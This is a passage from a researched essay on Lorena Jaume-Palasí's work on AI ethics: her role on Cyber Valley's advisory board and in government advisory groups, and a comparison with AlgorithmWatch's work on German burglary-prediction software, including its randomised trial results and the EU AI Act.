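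Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, recalls there that he arrived to give a lecture and only gradually realised that the banners had something to do with him. He concedes that researchers had never tried to tell the town's residents what they were doing.

The state's science minister appointed Cyber Valley's Public Advisory Board in August 2019. Its nine named members included Jaume-Palasí, several professors, a start-up founder and a student from the climate movement Fridays for Future, and a town councillor was to join them. Cyber Valley had a research fund of €5 million for four years, paid for by its industrial partners. A separate committee chose the projects based on scientific excellence. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Cyber Valley establishes Public Advisory Board* (2019), the board could read every application to the fund, attend the committee's selection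 meetings, ask for information and raise concerns.

Suppose a group wanted money for software that predicts how pedestrians will move. A board member could have asked whether police might use it to follow a demonstration, and could have recommended changes. The committee could still have approved the project unchanged.

This was still more than many ethics boards get, since the members saw applications before the fund awarded the money. But the board reviewed only projects that applied to the fund, and only Cyber Valley's own research groups could apply. It therefore gave the students no say over Amazon's presence in the town, which was their main objection.

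The board published a mission statement in December 2020. The current text, on Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* page, holds individual researchers responsible for their research. It says the board has "neither the mandate nor the authority" to prevent their work and usually has no interest in doing so. The board's task is to give advice and help researchers argue about ethics. Regina Ammicht Quinn, the ethicist who speaks for the board, describes reviewing proposals as one of its "initial" responsibilities, so the reviews may have stopped. The fund's original four years would have ended in 2023.

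There is little record of what Jaume-Palasí herself did on the board. At its second meeting, in November 2019, the board recommended that scientists consider possible applications and their effects on society early in their research. Cyber Valley (2019) mentions the EU's ethics guidelines as a possible basis for helping them do so. Jaume-Palasí had worked on those guidelines, so she may have suggested them, but any member could have.

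Her infrastructure argument also points to a weakness in this kind of review, since an application for basic research contains few signs of what the software may do once whole institutions depend on it. Asking researchers to imagine later uses helps somewhat, but someone would also have to review the software again once it had spread, which was not part of the board's task.

The board's page now lists six members. She is one of the four who are original members, and the page still gives her affiliation as the Ethical Tech Society.

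### Advising governments

Spain's government appointed Jaume-Palasí to an expert group on artificial intelligence and big data in 2017, before she founded The Ethical Tech Society. Her biographies translate the group's name in several ways, including "Council of Eminent Persons". In 2021, CIDOB still described her as an adviser to Spain's government and to the United Nations. It is unclear whether the government role referred to the 2017 group or a later one, or when it ended.

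Jaume-Palasí at first represented AlgorithmWatch on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In August 2019, ten months after AlgorithmWatch had left, the University of Stuttgart still called her a member and credited her with helping to develop the group's ethics guidelines, which had come out that April. By September 2020, Ars Electronica's *Key Note* (2020) called her a former member, but this need not mean that she resigned, because the group had finished its work that July. It is unclear whether she represented her new organisation or only herself after AlgorithmWatch left.

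One of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI, societal and environmental well-being, is close to her concern with collective effects. The group had 52 members, so this similarity is only weak evidence of her influence.

### Public events

Jaume-Palasí was also due to help launch the School of Disobedience at Berlin's Volksbühne theatre on 6 May, probably in 2019. She was to discuss AI for the common good with Payal Arora, who researches digital culture outside the West. In her announcement, *Talk at the iconic Volksbühne theatre on AI for the common good*, Arora complains that people mostly picture AI as a tool of oppression. In September 2020 Jaume-Palasí gave an online keynote for Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology. No transcript of either event has been found.

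The CIDOB interview, also a public video conversation, is a better record of how she argued in front of a general audience. She said that laws are not neutral and science is not objective. In her account, European lawmakers have tried to define the essence of a human being, assumed they could step outside their own circumstances, and then written rules for everyone. She thought designers of algorithms repeat the mistake, because broad universal categories can't capture how ambivalent and complex a person is.

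This is a fair description of what goes wrong when a filter classifies a joke as a threat, but it is a weaker criticism of law. A rule that applies to everyone will fit some people badly, but it also stops officials from inventing a different rule for each person.

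## How it differed from AlgorithmWatch: the case of burglary prediction

AlgorithmWatch and Jaume-Palasí both wrote about software that German state police used to predict burglaries, and criminologists tested one such program in a randomised experiment. Burglary prediction is therefore the best available case for comparing the two organisations. The comparison relies on Jaume-Palasí's 2020 essay for the Ethical Tech Society's position.

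### How AlgorithmWatch gathers evidence

Much of AlgorithmWatch's work is finding out which systems are in use. With the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, it produced *Automating Society 2019* (2019), an inventory of automated decision-making in 12 EU countries. Spielkamp edited it, and the journalist Brigitte Alfter coordinated the researchers who covered each country. The second edition, *Automating Society Report 2020*, covered 16 countries. Its chapter on Germany (Well, 2020) describes, for example, software at the federal migration office that estimates from a two-minute recording how closely an asylum seeker's speech matches a particular dialect. The entries are short and rely mostly on documents and press reports, but readers learn from them that a system exists, who runs it and what it is for.

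OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland launched in February 2018, examined a single system in more depth. SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit bureau, and its scores can decide whether somebody gets a loan or a phone contract. It keeps its scoring formula secret, but data protection law lets people see the data it holds on them. The campaigners raised money from the public and asked volunteers to request their own records and donate copies. Journalists at Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk then analysed more than 2,000 of these. They found that SCHUFA rated some people as a higher risk although it held nothing negative about them. The volunteers were not a random sample, so the journalists could not tell how common such cases were.

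The campaign began while Jaume-Palasí was apparently still AlgorithmWatch's director. It used each person's right to access their own file to look for patterns that nobody could see in a single file. This method would not work for a forecast about a street, because no resident has a file to request.

AlgorithmWatch now has a sister organisation in Zurich. No current figure for AlgorithmWatch's staff or budget was found, but it publishes a lot. In 2025 and 2026 it published work on apps that create fake nude images, Google's AI search summaries, border surveillance and the energy use of data centres. It also asked the public to report cases of algorithmic discrimination and ran a fellowship for reporters.

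### How the software predicts a burglary

After one break-in, the risk of another nearby rises for several days, probably because burglars often return to an area they have learned is easy to get into and out of. Criminologists call the later break-ins near repeats.

PRECOBS, a program from a private German company, tries to recognise the start of such a series. The company first analyses about five years of local burglaries. It looks for details that tended to precede a near repeat, such as the method of entry, the stolen goods and the type of house, and for details that suggested a one-off burglary. It also marks the areas where near repeats were common.

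Suppose a burglar levers open the terrace door of a flat on a Monday afternoon and takes jewellery. The police record the case, and PRECOBS imports it in one of three daily updates. If the details fit the pattern and the flat lies in a marked area, the program proposes an alert, which a trained officer accepts or rejects. If the officer accepts it, patrols pay extra attention to a circle of 500 metres around the flat for seven days, including the Monday. The officers who operate the program can also raise alerts themselves, for instance when a burglary happens just outside a marked area.

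This version of PRECOBS used no machine learning and did not score suspects. To satisfy data protection officials, it worked with units of at least five households instead of exact addresses. But its operators could see commercial data that sorted neighbourhoods by their residents' social status and lifestyle.

By about 2018, six of Germany's 16 states used some kind of crime-forecasting software, according to *Vor die Lage kommen*, a policy brief from the Berlin think tank interface. Well later listed PRECOBS in Bavaria, KLB-operativ in Hesse, KrimPro in Berlin, SKALA in North Rhine-Westphalia and PreMAP in Lower Saxony. Baden-Württemberg had stopped using PRECOBS in 2019 because of problems with data quality. Of these systems, only SKALA appears in a recent source, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026), which was current as of June. It is unclear whether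 the other four states still use theirs.

### What Jaume-Palasí asked and what AlgorithmWatch wrote

Jaume-Palasí accepted that burglary prediction software might help a police force with few officers plan its patrols. She complained that because the software used no personal data, data protection authorities had no jurisdiction over it, and so nobody thoroughly assessed its impact.

She thought this left several questions open. Police records might cover some districts more fully than others, and the software might then amplify ethnic bias and damage the city's social cohesion. If police became more visible in poorer areas, residents might feel safer, or those who could afford it might move away. She also asked whether the forecasts were part of any broader strategy for preventing burglary.

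At least one authority took more interest than her account suggests. In the press release *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017), the state's data protection commissioner, Stefan Brink, said his office had followed PRECOBS from the start and considered it lawful. But he doubted that it was much use, and argued that only a clear and proven gain in security could justify restricting people's freedoms. A data protection authority could evidently look beyond personal data, although Brink weighed effectiveness against individual liberty and did not mention what the patrols might do to a neighbourhood.

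AlgorithmWatch did not raise this at first either. In 2020, Well gave the burglary programs one paragraph, which named them and briefly explained their purpose. The organisation's later work is much closer to Jaume-Palasí's questions. *Algorithmic Policing*, its explainer from March 2025, argued that predicted hotspots tend to be places where minorities live and work, and that everyone there is more likely to be checked by police. Officers record these checks, the records enter the crime data, and the software sends the police back to the same places.

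This feedback argument is weaker for burglary than for many other crimes, because the police usually learn of a burglary from the victim. During the trial in Baden-Württemberg, a person fleeing a police check dropped a bag containing several hundred grams of marijuana. Such a find adds to the local drug statistics, but PRECOBS would not count it as a burglary. The explainer's main German example is "KbO", the Berlin police's abbreviation for places they designate as having high crime, where they may check people without suspicion. Berlin used a separate program, KrimPro, to predict burglaries.

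AlgorithmWatch has also pressed for changes in the law. Its *Automating Injustice* used public information to examine selected systems in German policing, criminal justice and prisons, and recommended a firmer legal basis and stronger safeguards. On AlgorithmWatch's behalf, Sonja Peteranderl did the German research for *New technology, old injustice* (2025), a comparison of four countries by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Statewatch wants a ban on such systems, as Wahl (2025) reported in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*.

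### What the experiment found

Recorded burglaries in Germany fell from 167,136 in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017, in places with and without prediction software. Comparing the figures before and after a police force bought PRECOBS would therefore probably have overstated the program's effect. The Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg evaluated a first pilot in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe in the winter of 2015–16, but it had no control group and could not determine whether the software worked.

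*Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) reports on the second pilot, which used random assignment. Whenever an operator accepted a prediction, a web application decided with equal odds whether to forward the alert to the local police or withhold it. If it withheld the alert, the local officers carried on as usual. Gerstner and Dohse then counted further burglaries within 500 metres and seven days.

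The police responded to the alerts. Their cars spent 100 to 125% more time than normal in the circles after a forwarded alert, compared with about 30 to 75% more after other burglaries.

The effect on crime is much less certain. Silent alerts were followed by an average of 0.42 further burglaries. Forwarded alerts were followed by 0.16 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.311). The estimated reduction rose to 0.29 and became statistically significant only after Gerstner and Dohse adjusted for other factors, above all the distance to the nearest motorway or trunk road.

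Adjusting for the distance to a main road was sensible, because with only 164 alerts, chance may have left the two groups unbalanced. But the researchers also adjusted for the increase in police presence, which is partly a result of forwarding the alert, and this can distort the adjusted figure. They call the effect moderate.

Even if the figure of 0.29 is right, the police prevented only one burglary for every three or four alerts. They spent about 70 officer-hours on each alert, or roughly 240 hours per prevented burglary, though officers would have spent some of that time in the area anyway. AlgorithmWatch goes slightly too far in asserting a "complete lack of evidence" that predictive systems reduce the crimes they target, since there is some evidence for PRECOBS, though it is weak.

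Burglars may also have moved a few streets away. The manufacturer counts near repeats over a wider area than the patrol circle. In that area, at least one further burglary followed 35% of forwarded alerts, compared with 26% of silent ones. Among alerts that operators had raised themselves, the gap was larger, 37% against 16%, and statistically significant. Gerstner and Dohse mention displacement as a possible reason but could not test it. If that is the reason, the patrols protected one neighbourhood at the expense of the next. Checking whether the software handled personal data would not reveal this effect.

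### How her questions hold up

Coverage differed most clearly between town and country. During the first pilot, only three of 69 burglaries in the rural district of Calw fell within the areas where PRECOBS could readily produce an alert, compared with about 64% of 274 burglaries in the city of Karlsruhe. There were few burglaries in the countryside, and series of burglaries may be rarer there, so the gap need not mean that the data were biased. But it counts against the idea that the software helps most where officers are scarce, at least if those places are rural.

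The evaluation did not compare neighbourhoods by income or ethnic background. In an interview, an operator said that the villa districts saw perhaps one burglary a year, often by professionals who don't usually commit a series of burglaries in one area. If so, the richest streets would seldom receive alerts, though this doesn't show that most alerts fell on the poorest.

Jaume-Palasí worried that residents might leave in large numbers, which this program seems unlikely to cause. An alert lasted a week, and the company redrew the marked areas for each summer and winter. A system that sent patrols to the same streets for years would be more likely to cause such departures.

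Identity checks are a more immediate concern. In the first pilot, officers carried out an average of 16.5 identity checks and 9.4 vehicle checks per alert. For the second, Gerstner and Dohse withheld detailed figures on checks for tactical reasons. Neither evaluation shows whom officers checked, so it is impossible to say whether they stopped some groups more than others. The policy brief from interface concluded that predictive policing as practised in Germany did not interfere with civil rights. That is defensible for the forecast itself, but someone stopped while walking home through the circle might well disagree. Such checks also complicate Jaume-Palasí's argument, because the harm would fall on an identifiable person whose data the software had never processed.

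Some evidence on her question about the wider strategy comes from interviews with operators, who said that patrol officers took instructions more seriously when an alert came with them. In three cases where an alert had been withheld for the experiment, officers asked why there hadn't been one. The interviewees suspected that their colleagues had begun to "think in triggers", which are the details the program treats as signs of a series. This is only an impression from four interviews, but it fits her claim that software can add a second set of norms to an institution. In a survey of 730 officers after the first pilot, opinion on the method was split roughly in half, and officers who handled many alerts were more often against continuing.

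### The same gap in the AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A program that gave a 19-year-old a high burglary score because of his personality profile would fall under the ban. AlgorithmWatch notes that the ban does not cover predictions about geographic areas or software that supports a human assessment.

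The European Commission's guidelines on banned practices, also from February 2025, likewise place geographic predictions outside the ban because they do not, in principle, assess a specific individual. A system can still fall under the ban if it then uses the location to score particular people.

Place-based forecasts also seem to escape the duties for high-risk systems, because the police uses on that list concern people, such as their risk of offending or becoming a victim, and not areas. If so, a police force would not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a forecast. PRECOBS might not count as AI under the Act at all, because its method is so simple. Jaume-Palasí wrote her essay more than a year before the Commission proposed the law, and the gap she described in data protection largely reappears in it, for nearly the same reason.

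### Where the real difference lies

AlgorithmWatch has defended collective interests as well as individual rights, so the record doesn't support contrasting it with The Ethical Tech Society as a defender of individuals alone. Its *Vision, Mission & Values* promises to call out harm to "human rights and the public good". In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch*, Spielkamp said that the new EU laws should protect collective interests as well as human rights, and gave the conditions for public debate as an example. He also warned, as Jaume-Palasí could have, that making face recognition more accurate for people of colour might simply produce more effective surveillance.

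Her criticism of data protection also predates The Ethical Tech Society, since she gave her 2017 talk in Kiel while she was still running AlgorithmWatch. No text of the talk has turned up, so it is only a guess that she already had the infrastructure argument in mind. But according to her biography for the event, Jaume-Palasí was writing regularly about public goods and discrimination, and was also on the advisory board of Code Red, an initiative against mass surveillance, which is a traditional civil-liberties cause. She probably got part of her later theory from AlgorithmWatch, or helped to introduce it there.

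The two organisations differed more in the kind of work they did. AlgorithmWatch can establish that five states run burglary programs, tell the public, and press for a change in the law. This takes researchers, money and years, and a catalogue entry may still omit what matters most about a system. Jaume-Palasí could explain why a program that is lawful and holds no personal data still needs an assessment, and she did so five years before AlgorithmWatch published its explainer. There is no evidence that she influenced the explainer, and American critics of predictive policing had made similar arguments earlier. She could not determine from her questions whether any neighbourhood had been harmed.

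Neither organisation collected the evidence that would settle this. The experiment in Baden-Württemberg had already divided the alerts at random, so the researchers could have asked residents in both sets of circles how safe they felt, and recorded whom the police stopped. That would have captured only the effects of a single week, but it would have given the police a way to measure at least two of the things Jaume-Palasí asked about.
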